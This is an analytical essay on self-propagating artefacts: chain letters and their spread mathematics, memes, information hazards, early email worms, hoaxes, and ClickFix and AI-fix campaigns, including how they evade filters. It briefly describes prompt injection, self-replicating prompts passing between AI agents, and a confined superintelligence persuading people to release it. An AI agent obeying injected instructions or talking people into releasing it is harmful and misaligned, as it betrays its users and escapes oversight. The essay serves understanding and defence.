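# Outputs that get their readers to run or spread them: self-propagating code, prompts and persuasive text

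## How an output can act through its reader

A chain letter asks its reader to copy it and send the copies to other people. *Chain Letter Evolution* (Daniel VanArsdale, 1998), which draws on an archive of more than 900 dated letters, finds texts from more than a thousand years ago that used superstition to get people to copy them. Around 1905, English-language letters began to set a number of copies and a deadline. The most common kind in the following decades promised good luck to people who sent the copies and bad luck to people who did not. One letter from 1974 demands twenty copies within 95 hours and includes stories about earlier recipients to persuade the reader. In one story, a man had his secretary make the copies and won two million dollars in a lottery. In another, a man threw the letter away and died nine days later.

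A paper chain letter reaches a second mailbox only if somebody copies it, buys stamps and posts it. One recipient, whose account appears on the *Chain Letters Home Page*, said getting the letter was like getting an overdue bill for about $20 in postage, envelopes and photocopying. The letter then stayed taped to that person's wall for about ten years.

Other outputs work in the same way. A harmful command on a web page has no effect until a visitor runs it, and an instruction hidden in an email has none until a person or AI system follows it. An *artefact* is anything that someone produces and a reader takes in, such as a message, program, prompt, image or document. The *reader* is the person or language-processing software that may then act on it. *Execution* means running the artefact as code or following it as an instruction. An artefact is *self-propagating* if it causes readers or machines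 to make and pass on further copies.

### Running an artefact and spreading it

In the luck letter, execution and spread are almost the same act, because the main instruction is to copy. They are separate acts in the money chain letter, which first appeared in the United States in 1935 under the name "Send-a-Dime". Recipients were supposed to send money to an earlier sender on a list of names and mail out copies with their own names added at the bottom. A recipient could send the money without mailing any copies or, less honestly, mail the copies and keep the dime.

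The biologist Richard Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, drew the distinction in general terms. A virus of any kind, he argued, needs surroundings with two qualities: a readiness to copy information accurately, and a readiness to obey the instructions in the information. Cells have both, and so do computers. But nothing guarantees that the two go together, and there are artefacts for each combination:

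- *Run but not spread.* A program erases the disk of the person who opens it and has no part that makes copies. The command in a ClickFix fraud, in which a false error page persuades a person to paste and run it, can likewise do all its damage on one machine.
- *Spread but not run.* A magazine for computer hobbyists once printed the full text of a virus program, as Dawkins recalls. The press run multiplied the code, and no sheet of paper executed it. (A reader could have typed it in, which is presumably why so many people condemned the magazine.) A catchphrase is a purer case, since it contains nothing to carry out.
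- *Both.* On 2 November 1988 a program that has since gone by the name of the Internet Worm copied itself across networked computers, and by Dawkins's figures it had clogged around 6,000 of them within 24 hours. Each machine that ran it became a source of more copies.

When an artefact both spreads and does harm, the harm can limit the spread. A program that wrecks every computer on arrival will not reach many computers, because the damage stops the copying and alerts the owner. Dawkins points out that some virus writers therefore chose small or random damage, while others set a date for the damage to begin, after the program had had time to spread. Little visible harm early on is therefore poor evidence that an artefact is harmless.

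### Programs, language models and agents

A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. A *Trojan horse* is a program that a user runs willingly because it appears to be something else, such as a game. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. A Trojan horse cannot copy itself, so it spreads only when people find it attractive and give it to each other. In this way it resembles a chain letter more than a worm does, even though it is code.

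A *language model* is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text it receives, called its *prompt*. A model that only writes replies can do little unless a person acts on them. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let its output send messages, change files or run programs. *Prompt injection* is text that someone places in material a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

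Before AI agents existed, instructions had to be either exact code, which a computer runs automatically, or prose, which a person can follow but may also ignore. An agent can take instructions in prose and act on them automatically. This makes self-replicating prompts possible. Such a prompt makes a model repeat it in output that other models will read, so it can spread like a chain letter without a person passing it on. People can also do the copying for a model, as some users have done with the texts of "spiral" personas, which are chatbot characters that tend to talk mystically.

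### The reproduction number

Whether an artefact dies away or keeps going depends first of all on its *reproduction number*, R: the average number of new spreaders that one spreader produces. Suppose that every sender of a chain letter mails ten copies, always to people who have never seen it, and that each recipient independently becomes a sender with the same probability p. Then

R = 10 × p.

Take p = 8%, so that R = 0.8. One sender produces 0.8 new senders on average, those produce 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. Adding up the generations, with the first sender included, gives

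1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

A chain begun by one sender therefore has five senders on average, who mail fifty letters between them, but chains vary widely in size. None of the first ten recipients mails any letters with probability 0.92^10, or about 43%, and the chain then has a single sender. A few chains reach dozens of senders, but all of them eventually end.

Now let p = 12%, so that R = 1.2. The expected number of senders grows by a fifth in each generation and has no ceiling, yet most chains still fail. Write q for the probability that a chain begun by one sender eventually dies out. Take one of the ten copies. Its line comes to an end if the recipient does not become a sender, which has probability 0.88, or if the recipient does become a sender and the chain from there dies out in its turn, which has probability 0.12 × q. So one copy leads nowhere in the long run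 with probability 0.88 + 0.12q. The whole chain dies only if all ten copies lead nowhere, and since the recipients act independently, the probabilities multiply:

q = (0.88 + 0.12q)^10.

To solve this, start with q = 0 on the right-hand side and feed each answer back in. The first answer is 0.88^10 ≈ 0.28, the chance that the chain stops with the first sender. The second is (0.88 + 0.12 × 0.28)^10 ≈ 0.40, the chance that it has stopped by the next generation. After that come 0.48 and 0.52, and the values settle at about 0.66. (The equation also has the solution q = 1, but when R is above 1 the smaller solution is the right one. When R is 1 or less, q = 1 is the only solution between 0 and 1, and the chain is certain to end.)

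So about two chains in three die out even though R is above 1. They die early, when there are so few senders that chance alone can end them. If someone starts ten separate chains, the probability that all ten die out is 0.66^10, or between 1 and 2 percent.

Real chain letters seem to have had an R close to 1, the line between growth and decline. VanArsdale gives the example of a letter that asks for twenty copies and has a steady circulation. Five in every hundred recipients send all twenty, so a hundred letters lead to another hundred and R is 1. If a small change to the text persuades one more person in a hundred, a hundred letters lead to 120 and R is 1.2. The speed of spread also depends on the time from one receipt to the next. Successive recipients of one letter wrote 72 dates on it, from August 1979 to December 1980, which give an average of 7.0 days. Another letter with 34 dates gives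 7.8. At one generation a week, an R of 1.2 doubles the circulation in about 27 days. Starting from twenty copies, the improved letter would reach a circulation of some 26 million after eighteen months.

That last figure comes from a smooth growth curve, which ignores the chance that an improvement dies out early, while it has few copies. Twenty copies at 6% in the equation above give q ≈ 0.67, so about two in three such improvements would disappear before anyone noticed them. The dates are also a selected sample, since only a letter from an unbroken line can carry a long list. Still, the archive contains takeovers like those the arithmetic predicts. In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending in "It Works" to one letter, and within a few years that letter's descendants had replaced the millions of similar letters without the postscript. "It Works" may not be the whole reason, because the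 postscript also repeated the sentence "Do not send money". VanArsdale thinks this repetition helped considerably by reassuring people who would otherwise have taken the letter for a money scheme and thrown it away.

The simple model assumes that every recipient is new, but real recipients get the letter again, or get a rival, and are less willing to copy the second time. VanArsdale calls this immunization. In his example, one of ten people who would have copied an older letter has just copied a newer one and throws the older away. The older letter's R drops from 1 to 0.9, its circulation halves about every 46 days, and after two years it is nearly extinct. The model also treats people as interchangeable, but some copy habitually and send to the same friends each time, so a few people may receive several copies while others receive none. VanArsdale suspects that habitual senders with links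 to one another formed a larger and more closely connected group than chance would produce, though he has little data. If he is right, a single R for the whole population would understate how well a letter did inside that group and overstate how well it did elsewhere.

The model also leaves out changes to the text. Some of the most successful changes in the archive began as copying errors, such as a demand for 24 copies where an earlier letter had asked for 5 copies within 24 hours. If the same share of recipients were willing to comply, that error would make R almost five times as large. The share presumably fell, because making 24 copies was much more work than making 5, at least until photocopiers became common.

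### What people kept and what they altered

In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) reconstructed the family tree of 33 versions of one luck letter, using methods meant for genomes. Bennett had collected the letters between 1980 and 1995, and most were faded photocopies of typescripts. People probably photocopied a letter until it was barely legible, and then someone retyped it and introduced new mistakes.

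The usual technique in genetics, which lines up matching passages in order and counts the differences, failed here. Two letters had their sentences in a different order, which disrupted the alignment, and three short letters looked closely related only because short texts have less room to differ. The three researchers used file compression instead. A compression program shrinks a file by finding repetition, so if two letters share a lot of text, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. The researchers used the space saved to calculate a relatedness score between 0, for letters with nothing in common, and 1, for identical ones. A standard program then turned the scores for all the pairs into a tree.

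The tree was almost "perfect" in the technical sense that letters with the same peculiarity nearly always sat on the same branch. The parts the letter needed to keep circulating did not change at all. The mishaps of people who broke the chain changed more. Unfamiliar names and sums of money changed most, because a typist cannot tell from the meaning that they are wrong. The 33 letters contain 23 different names for one office employee and 25 for the supposed author. Some changes came in pairs. In the older versions, a General Welch "lost his life" but won money before "his death". In the later ones, he is Gene Welch, who "lost his wife", and the money arrives before "her death". Either change alone would have made the story nonsensical.

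One letter had features from two distant branches. Bennett and colleagues' best explanation was that somebody had combined two versions.

The tree is open to question because only 14 of the letters had dates and the researchers chose by hand where to put the root. They think the title about love came before the title about a kiss, based on the shape of the tree and on which sequence of money errors is simplest. VanArsdale's *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* offers more than 170 letters of the same family for testing such methods.

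The vital parts stayed constant, but people did not necessarily copy the request for copies with special care. A letter that lost its request would have stopped with its next reader, so Bennett's collection could hardly have contained one. Over a longer period even the request changed. The usual quota in luck letters rose from five copies to twenty around 1959, when hardly any office had a photocopier.

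### Self-copying sentences and the virus comparison

The habit of describing such texts as viruses comes mostly from Dawkins and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for units of culture that pass from mind to mind by imitation. His examples in Time's *The Selfish Meme* include tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. In 1981 a reader named Stephen Walton sent Hofstadter, then a columnist for Scientific American, some sentences written to get readers to copy them. Smithsonian magazine's *What Defines a Meme?* reprints a few. The simplest is "Copy me!", and another promises three wishes in return for copying it. Hofstadter published the idea in his column and pointed out that doing so had put Walton's "viral text" in every copy of the magazine.

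*The Power of the Meme Meme* summarises the series that Hofstadter's readers sent in, which runs from the bare command "Copy me!" through threats and promises to full chain letters. The additions are ways to raise p, because they give readers a reason to comply that the bare command lacks. They still often fail, and *The Power of Memes* points out that not every cult or chain letter built on threats and promises succeeds.

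In 1991 Dawkins extended the comparison to human minds, and above all to religion. He argued that brains have both of the qualities a virus needs, though in a weaker form than cells or computers. They copy well enough for regional accents to persist, and they obey often enough for most children to follow their parents' religion. The claim about copying is easier to accept than the claim about obedience. Children who take on their parents' beliefs may be obeying an instruction, but they may just as well be trusting people who are usually right, and the statistic fits both explanations. Dawkins grants that people obey orders only sometimes.

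Most ideas also change whenever somebody retells them, and nobody can say exactly where one idea ends and the next begins. This is a large part of why a science of memes never took hold. A *Journal of Memetics* started in 1997 and lasted eight years, according to Smithsonian magazine. Chain letters, computer code and prompts don't have this problem, because each is a definite string of characters that one can compare with its copies.

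For sorting artefacts, the most useful part of Dawkins's essay is his distinction between good programs and viruses. He argued that good programs spread because people try them, judge them and recommend them, while a virus spreads only because it contains the instruction to spread it. This was his reply to the objection that his standard makes every popular idea a virus. A recipe and a luck letter could have the same reproduction number, and people copy and follow both. But cooks pass on the recipe because the dish was good, while people passed on the luck letter whether or not anybody's luck had changed.

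## Whether these outputs are information hazards

A luck letter is an awkward fit for the term *information hazard* because it can spread without being true. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the term as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information because many of its harms are obvious, such as the harm of believing that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He was interested in cases people overlook, where accurate information leaves someone worse off.

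### The closest entries in Bostrom's list

Bostrom names about thirty types of information hazard, and several come close to the outputs discussed here. A *data hazard* is a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented, since a vivid account of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account does not. Information poses a *temptation hazard* when it weakens someone's self-control, as a loving description of a fine wine might do to a recovering alcoholic. A *neuropsychological hazard* exists only because of how human brains happen to work, and Bostrom's real-world example is flickering lights that trigger epileptic seizures.

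The fifth is the *information system hazard*, in which some input or interaction makes a non-human information system behave badly. Bostrom includes worms, viruses and Trojan horses in this category. He counts only harm with an informational cause, so a laptop that breaks when dropped does not qualify.

Several of these types concern what a reader feels or wants, so they can include texts that move people to act. But in a footnote, Bostrom says he does not count harm that utterances cause through their "performative functions" as an information hazard. This means using words to do something, such as give an order, rather than to describe something. His example is a dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" The proclamation can cause a lot of harm, but Bostrom considers it a trivial case.

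### The argument against the label

Put together, the truth condition and the footnote suggest a short argument:

1. An information hazard needs true information.
2. A command or a program is neither true nor false.
3. So a command or a program is not an information hazard.

The second premise has good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* divides meaningful content into factual content, which describes a situation, and instructional content, which helps to bring one about. Orders, invitations, chess moves and software are all instructional. Advice to use only batteries of the same voltage, for example, can't be true or false. But a signal can be both factual and instructional. A flashing dashboard light can mean both that the battery is flat and that it needs recharging. Similarly, a ClickFix page falsely claims that something is wrong with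 the computer and also tells the visitor to paste a command, an instruction that is neither true nor false. The premise holds for the command alone, but people seldom encounter one on its own.

The first premise is true by stipulation, because Bostrom wrote "true" into his definition. His usage therefore does not depend on whether false content can be information at all, which philosophers dispute. A blog post, The Informational Turn's *Information and Truth*, argues that it cannot, partly because it is odd to call one thing both information and misinformation. Bostrom's own list is a bigger problem for the premise. It includes worms among the causes of information system hazards, though a worm is neither true nor false. He is describing inputs that disturb the machine itself, not true information about how to attack it. He seems to have relaxed the truth condition for computers without saying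 so.

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a command that is not true can still give rise to true information, such as the fact that a text contains it. In Bostrom's example, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and is committed to doing whatever it tells him, but he does not know that it contains the sentence "Thou shalt drink sea water". If he finds out, he may drink sea water and be harmed by the true information that the scripture tells him to.

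Applied without limits, this reasoning would contradict the footnote about the dictator. A general who hears the proclamation also learns the true fact that the dictator has ordered an invasion, and acts on it. Any command that someone obeys would then count as an information hazard.

One way to narrow the category is to ask whether an accurate report of the artefact would do the same harm as the artefact. A friend who tells Bob what the scripture says puts him in as much danger as the scripture does. The invasion order is less clear, since some generals would march on a reliable report and others would wait for the order itself. A worm clearly fails the test, because it infects a computer that runs its code, while a description of it infects nothing. An accurate report of a ClickFix page has the opposite effect from the page, because people who hear that it asks visitors to paste a harmful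 command are less likely to paste it. The sea-water example therefore shows that some commands create information hazards for readers who have already decided to obey the source, but it doesn't extend the category to artefacts that work only on readers who misunderstand them.

### Replies in defence of the label

Someone could object that a program does convey true information about how to produce an effect. The Informational Turn rewrites a list of directions from one point to another (50 metres straight, turn left, and so on) as a single statement that travelling this way will get you there, which is either true or false. By the same method, a program that erases disks becomes the statement that running it erases the disk. That statement is true and useful to a would-be attacker, so publishing the code is an ordinary data hazard.

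The translation comes out differently for the victim. Directions have a stated goal, and the post argues that a list of steps that does not reach its goal is not instructional information. The stated goal of a ClickFix command is to clear an error or to prove that the visitor is human. The command translates into a false statement if it is paired with that goal, and into a true statement that would have warned the victim off if it is paired with its real effect. Either way, learning a truth is not what harms the victim. The same code can therefore be an information hazard when an attacker studies it but not when a victim runs it.

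Another option is to strike "true" from the definition. The definition would then cover worms and commands, but also every harmful lie and honest mistake. It would also conflict with how people who work on language models use the term. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) quotes Bostrom and applies the term to models that leak or correctly infer true sensitive information, such as trade secrets. One taxonomy that *The AI risk repository* (2024) builds on lists information hazards, misinformation harms and malicious uses as separate areas. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) also limits the term to accurate information. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes the rule "Don't provide information hazards", while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a separate commitment against the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

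Beyond convention, there is a practical reason to separate the hazards of true information from those of false information, which is that they can call for different responses. Holding back a pathogen's genetic sequence may reduce the risk it poses, whereas the victim of a false error page needs more accurate information. The contrast is imperfect, since Bostrom notes that some information hazards come from partial information and that the best response may be to supply the rest. According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, some people also use the term too narrowly, applying it only to truths that hurt the person who learns them. The post suggests calling those "knowledge hazards" and notes that the most worrying information hazards harm other people.

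A harmful command to a person doesn't seem to belong with worms and viruses, even if a person who follows instructions is an information system. Bostrom grants in a footnote that the brain is an information system in a sense, but he leaves brains out of the category because the risks that arise from intelligence in general are too varied for grouping them together to be very illuminating. This seems right for people, since calling a person a system doesn't explain why some visitors paste the command and others don't.

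AI agents make Bostrom's boundary between human and non-human readers harder to defend. An email might tell its reader to forward the recipient's files to a stranger. If an AI agent complies, the case fits Bostrom's definition of an information system hazard, because an input has made a non-human system behave badly. The definition does not apply if a human assistant complies, although the words and the harm are the same. Bostrom did foresee one output that works through human readers. He suggests that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might persuade people to release it and do its bidding. But he classed this as an *artificial intelligence hazard* because the threat comes from the abilities of the program that writes the text, whereas a chain letter needs no such author.

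### Supplying the means and supplying the wish

These artefacts can be classified by whether they are true or by what the reader lacked beforehand. An *enabling* artefact gives the means to someone who already wants to do harm, while a *motivating* artefact makes the reader want to act.

Suppose that 100,000 people read something, that 1 in 1,000 of them already wants to do a certain kind of harm, and that 1 in 100 of those could manage it unaided. The expected number who do it is

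100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.

Suppose 100,000 people read an artefact, 1 in 1,000 of them wants to do a particular harm, and 1 in 100 of those succeeds, so that one person does the harm. A blueprint that raises the success rate to 1 in 20 brings the number to 5. An appeal that teaches nobody anything, but raises the share who want to do the harm to 1 in 100, brings it to 10. An artefact that does both brings it to 50. These figures are invented and assume that the newly persuaded are as capable as the others, but they show why the two kinds of artefact call for attention to different readers. An enabling artefact adds to the harm only through people who already want to do it, so its effect depends heavily on who gets it, while a motivating artefact can add to the harm through any reader.

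People can run or spread these outputs without wanting to do harm. Someone who pastes a ClickFix command wants a working computer, and the page presents the harmful command as a way to get one. Most people who sent luck letters presumably wanted good luck, or at least to avoid bad luck.

Motivating text can also be true information, so this division differs from the one between true information and everything else. The description of the wine, for example, motivates readers and may be entirely accurate, which would make it an information hazard. Bostrom's definition leaves out motivation by other means, such as orders and false claims.

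### Four test cases

A weapon blueprint is a clear example of an information hazard that enables harm. Blueprints that a machine can carry out are a more complicated case. Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files from which anyone with a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol. Some files are ready to print, some are design files that are not, and some are plain text about assembly and firearms law. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital gun-printing instructions to unlicensed people in the state, and the company sued on free-speech grounds. Circuit Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the complaint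 gave too few facts to tell whether the amendment covered the company's code. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the company now wants the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code.

The judges considered whether the files were expression, not whether they were true, so their answer does not decide whether the files are information hazards. The printer-ready file surely is one under Bostrom's definition, because it accurately specifies a weapon and the people who download it to make a pistol know what they will get. An artefact can therefore be an information hazard even if a machine executes it.

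Unlike the blueprint, the invasion order contains no technical information, but it gives the general a new reason to act. That reason depends on the dictator's authority. The same words from a stranger would have no effect unless the stranger forged the dictator's signature, and then the harm would come from the paper appearing to be a genuine order. A prompt injection resembles the forged order because it comes from someone with no authority to instruct the model.

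An email might falsely warn that a file the reader's computer needs in order to run is a virus, and tell the reader to delete it and alert everyone they know. Bostrom's definition excludes this email both because its claim is false and because the rest consists of commands. The email contains no harmful code, and the reader does all the damage and copying while trying to be careful.

The last case is a useful program with a hidden function, such as a game that also copies the player's passwords. The game works, and every sentence in its advertisement may be true. The code contains no claims, so any deception is in what the seller says or leaves out. A US appeals court made a similar distinction in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, which concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. On one of the fraud charges, the court found the false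 statements in the advertisements about the program's past profits, not in the program's recommendations. The game fits Bostrom's list as a Trojan horse that makes a computer behave badly, but that description omits the decisive step of a person choosing to run it.

### The working definition

In the rest of the discussion, "information hazard" keeps Bostrom's meaning, with the truth condition. The subject itself needs a definition that does not depend on truth or on the kind of reader:

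*An artefact is within the subject if its harm depends on a reader executing it or passing it on, and if what the artefact says or appears to be is what gets the reader to do so.*

This includes the ClickFix page, the false virus warning, the game with the hidden function, the forged order and the prompt injection, as well as chain letters and persona texts to the extent that they do harm. The author need not intend harm, so faulty code from a language model counts if a person runs it because it looks like a solution. The output may also be true. An accurate report that a bank is short of money, with a plea to tell all your friends, is both an information hazard and within the subject of this report.

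The definition excludes a weapon blueprint read by someone who already wanted the weapon, but includes one that comes with a call to print and share it. It also excludes a dictator's genuine order, which works through his authority, and a false article that misleads its readers but doesn't get anyone to run or forward anything. A worm that enters computers through a software flaw is excluded too, because no reader is involved.

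## Programs that people are talked into running, and how they differ from software flaws

A *software flaw* is an error in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its makers did not intend. The Internet Worm of 1988 entered many computers through such flaws, and the computers' owners did not have to open or run anything. Eleven months earlier, another program had jammed several international networks without exploiting a flaw. People ran it because its author had asked them to.

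### A greeting, a love letter and a warning

A student at the Clausthal University of Technology in West Germany wrote CHRISTMA EXEC in December 1987, apparently as a Christmas greeting for friends. (The final "s" is missing because IBM's mainframe system allowed only eight characters in a file name.) It was a *script*, a program stored as readable text, so recipients could read it before running it. In a comment near the top, the author told them that reading the file was no fun and that they should just run it. Anyone who ran it saw a Christmas tree made of typed characters. Meanwhile, the program searched two files that held the addresses of the user's correspondents and a record of earlier transfers, and sent a copy of itself to every address it found.

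The greeting therefore came from someone the recipient already knew. The program spread from the European academic network to its American counterpart and then to IBM's internal network, where the copies brought ordinary traffic to a halt. Almost all the harm came from the number of copies. Nobody knows how many people ran the program, and the figure of 350,000 terminals often mentioned in accounts of the incident is the size of IBM's network.

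ILOVEYOU began to spread from the Philippines on 4 May 2000. It was an email with that subject line and an attachment that looked like a love letter in a plain text file. The attachment was a script, but Windows by default hid the ending of the file name that would have shown this. When someone opened it, the script overwrote pictures and other files, tried to download a program that stole passwords, and emailed itself to every address in the user's Outlook address book. Estimates run to tens of millions of computers affected and billions of dollars in damage, though nobody could measure either precisely. The Pentagon and the British Parliament took email systems offline.

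People who ran CHRISTMA EXEC knew they were starting a program but were wrong about what it would do, while many who opened ILOVEYOU did not know they were starting a program.

Both scripts did the copying themselves, so they could spread with a smaller share of recipients responding than chain letters needed. A script that mails itself to fifty new people has an R above 1 if more than one in fifty of them open it, while a chain letter sent to ten people needs more than one in ten to pass it on. Email is also faster. Suppose that one recipient in ten opens the script, so that R is 5, and that a generation takes two hours. After ten hours, the fifth generation has 5^5 = 3,125 new spreaders. A chain letter with an R of 1.2 and one generation a week would need about 44 weeks to produce a generation that large. These numbers are invented, and the real R would have dropped quickly because colleagues'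 address books overlap so much, but they illustrate why offices had so little time to react.

The jdbgmgr.exe hoax of 2002 was an email that relied on its readers, rather than a script, to copy it. It warned of a virus in a file of that name, which had a teddy bear as its icon. The instructions were to search the computer for the file, delete it, and warn everyone in the address book, who had supposedly caught the virus too. The file was actually a harmless tool for Java programmers that Microsoft had supplied with Windows, and most people who deleted it probably noticed no difference.

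Readers who checked the story could end up more convinced by it. They searched for the file and found it, with its bear icon, but the file was there whether or not the warning was true. The email also claimed that antivirus programs could not detect the virus and that it lay dormant for two weeks, so a clean scan and a computer that worked normally were consistent with the warning. Antivirus companies listed the hoax among the most frequently reported of 2002. There is no good estimate of how many people deleted the file, because no program left traces to count.

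### How ClickFix works

ClickFix combines a false story about a technical problem, as in the hoax, with real malicious code, as in ILOVEYOU. The security company Proofpoint first observed it in March 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025* (2025). Microsoft reports that people come across the false page through a *phishing* email (one that imitates a trusted sender), a malicious advertisement, or an ordinary website that attackers have broken into.

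In May 2024, attackers sent tens of thousands of emails about payments and invoices to organisations in the United States and Canada. The attachment opened a picture of a Word document with an error message over it and a button marked "How to fix". Clicking the button silently copied malicious code to the clipboard. Instructions then told the reader how to open a command window and paste the code into it. When people follow such instructions, the command downloads more software, most often an *infostealer*, which collects passwords and other private data. It can also be a tool that gives the attacker control of the computer.

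Attackers have since changed the parts that made people hesitate. Windows Terminal, the command window used in some early campaigns, warns users who paste several lines at once. Microsoft thinks this warning may have put off potential victims, and that attackers moved to the Run box, a small window for starting programs, because most of their targets don't know what it is for. Attackers have also replaced many of the error messages with fake checks that the visitor is human. People complete real checks of this kind all the time, and few know how they work, so an odd extra step may not seem suspicious.

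Some campaigns also exploit the safety checks that people are taught to make. In June 2025, attackers imitated the US Social Security Administration in emails sent from a real Brazilian address they had taken over. The emails included links to the agency's real social media accounts. The main button went through a Google advertising address before reaching the fake site, so a careful recipient who hovered over it would have seen a Google address.

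In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) identified a variant it calls CrashFix, in which the problem is real. A person looking for an ad blocker clicks on an advertisement and installs an imitation of a well-known blocker from Google's official Chrome store. According to the Slovak security company ESET (2026), the extension does nothing noticeable for an hour, which makes it harder to connect with the crash that follows. It then crashes the browser and displays a security warning with a "fix". The problem returns after each restart until the user removes the extension. Someone who doubted the message could check and find that the browser was broken, much as readers of the 2002 hoax found the bear icon it described.

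### Why filters miss it

Email filters look for dangerous attachments, and many other defences look for *exploits*, which are inputs that take advantage of a software flaw. A ClickFix campaign can work without either. The email may contain only a link, and the page it leads to contains text, pictures and a copying function that many legitimate websites also use. The harmful command is only text until the visitor pastes it and one of the operating system's own tools runs it. To security software, this looks like the user starting a trusted program. Microsoft found that the malware often loads straight into memory and is seldom saved to disk as an ordinary program file, so file scanners have little to examine.

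macOS normally puts a downloaded application in a kind of quarantine, checks the developer's digital signature and looks for a record that Apple has scanned the software. A command that the user pastes into Terminal can avoid parts of this process, according to a Microsoft study of one campaign against Mac users.

The attackers behind that campaign also try to hide it from security checks. Microsoft found more than 250 web addresses belonging to the campaign. At first, each page had the malicious command in its source text, where a simple scanner could find it. Later pages collect details of the visitor's browser, screen and graphics hardware and send them to the attackers' server, which decides what to show. Visitors who appear to be using a real Mac get the lure, while simple crawlers, the programs that visit websites automatically, get a blank page. In Microsoft's tests, a request from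 a Windows browser got an innocent-looking decoy, such as the site of a freight company. A scan that finds nothing wrong with an address is therefore weak evidence that the address is safe.

Filters can stop some ClickFix attacks. Browsers can block known pages, and antivirus programs can recognise many of the lures, the commands and the malware that the commands download. Some of the best-known figures for ClickFix are counts of attacks that security software stopped.

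### What the figures count

ESET (2025) reported that its detections of ClickFix had risen by 517% in six months. In a press release about the same report, ESET (2025) gave the period as December 2024 to May 2025 and put ClickFix at nearly 8% of all blocked attacks. These figures count attempts that ESET's security products recognised, not how many people pasted a command.

ESET's detections of HTML/FakeCaptcha, its name for the lure pages, rose 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That figure leaves out the commands and the malware, which ESET detects under dozens of other names, so the company thinks the true number of attacks is probably higher.

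Detections must have fallen by more than half between the two rises, because ESET says that detections in the first half of 2026 were still below the level of the first boom, even after slightly more than doubling. With detections in the second half of 2024 set at 1, the first half of 2025 comes to 6.17, so the second half of 2025 was below 6.17 / 2.08, or about 3. This assumes that ESET counted the same thing throughout. In the first half of 2026, 7% of detections came from Slovakia, ESET's home market, which has between five and six million people. That share probably reflects where ESET has customers more than where attackers are active.

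The *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) found that attackers got in through ClickFix in 47% of attacks, compared with 35% for phishing, 10% for guessing common passwords on many accounts, 7% for malicious downloads from websites and manipulated search results, and 1% for software vulnerabilities. These percentages cover only attacks that got far enough for Microsoft Defender Experts, a service whose analysts look for signs of attack in customers' systems, to notify the customer.

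The same report contains a second set of figures, from the Microsoft team that investigates serious break-ins. Phishing accounts for 6% of that team's cases, other social engineering for 10% and attacks on flaws in public-facing applications for 11%. In a fifth of cases, the investigators did not identify how the attackers got in. A reader could therefore cite Microsoft to claim either that vulnerabilities hardly matter or that they matter about as much as deception. The two teams see different customers at different stages of an attack. ClickFix and phishing also overlap somewhat, since a phishing email often leads to a ClickFix page, so the ratio of 47 to 35 depends on how analysts classify those cases.

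The investigators' figures for the following year are mixed. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing rose from 7% to 23% of the break-ins, and that attacks on public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%. Other social engineering fell from 15% to 7%, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The starting values don't quite match those in the 2025 report, so small differences between years mean little. In its summary of the 2026 report, Microsoft (2026) still lists ClickFix among the techniques that make people a heavily exploited way in. ClickFix seems to have become common within about a year of its first appearance and to have stayed common, but the evidence does not support the claim that it causes about half of all break-ins.

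### Instructions that look like advice from an AI

*AI-fix* is ESET's name for a version of ClickFix that exploits people's trust in AI tools. Several AI companies let users publish pages they have made with a chatbot, and host those pages at the company's own web address. Attackers have used Anthropic's Artifact pages, OpenAI's Canvas and Microsoft's Copilot Pages to publish what look like troubleshooting guides for problems that do not exist, with a step that tells the reader to paste a harmful command.

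The visitor has two reasons to trust the guide. The web address is genuine, so the usual advice to check it does not help. The text also appears to be an answer from an AI system, and many people now ask AI systems about this sort of problem. Technical advice from a chatbot often includes a command to paste, so the harmful step looks less out of place here than in a test of whether the visitor is human.

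AI-fix works equally well whether a chatbot or the attacker wrote the page, because it relies on the visitor believing that an AI gave the advice. This distinguishes it from cases where a model's own faulty code does the damage. ESET believes that growing trust in AI tools helps these attacks. That is plausible, but the 108% rise it reports covers many kinds of lure pages and does not show how much the AI branding adds. After the visitor pastes the command, the attack proceeds like any other ClickFix attack.

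### Five differences from a software flaw

When an attacker exploits a software flaw, a program fails. In the Internet Worm's best-known method of entry, a program accepted more text than it had set aside memory for, and the surplus text took control of it. In a ClickFix attack, the browser copies text, the Run box runs a command and the network fetches a file, all as their makers intended, but the reader misunderstands what the command will do. ILOVEYOU falls between the two. Its script ran as designed, but Windows displayed file names in a poorly designed way that encouraged the mistake, which could reasonably be called a flaw in Windows.

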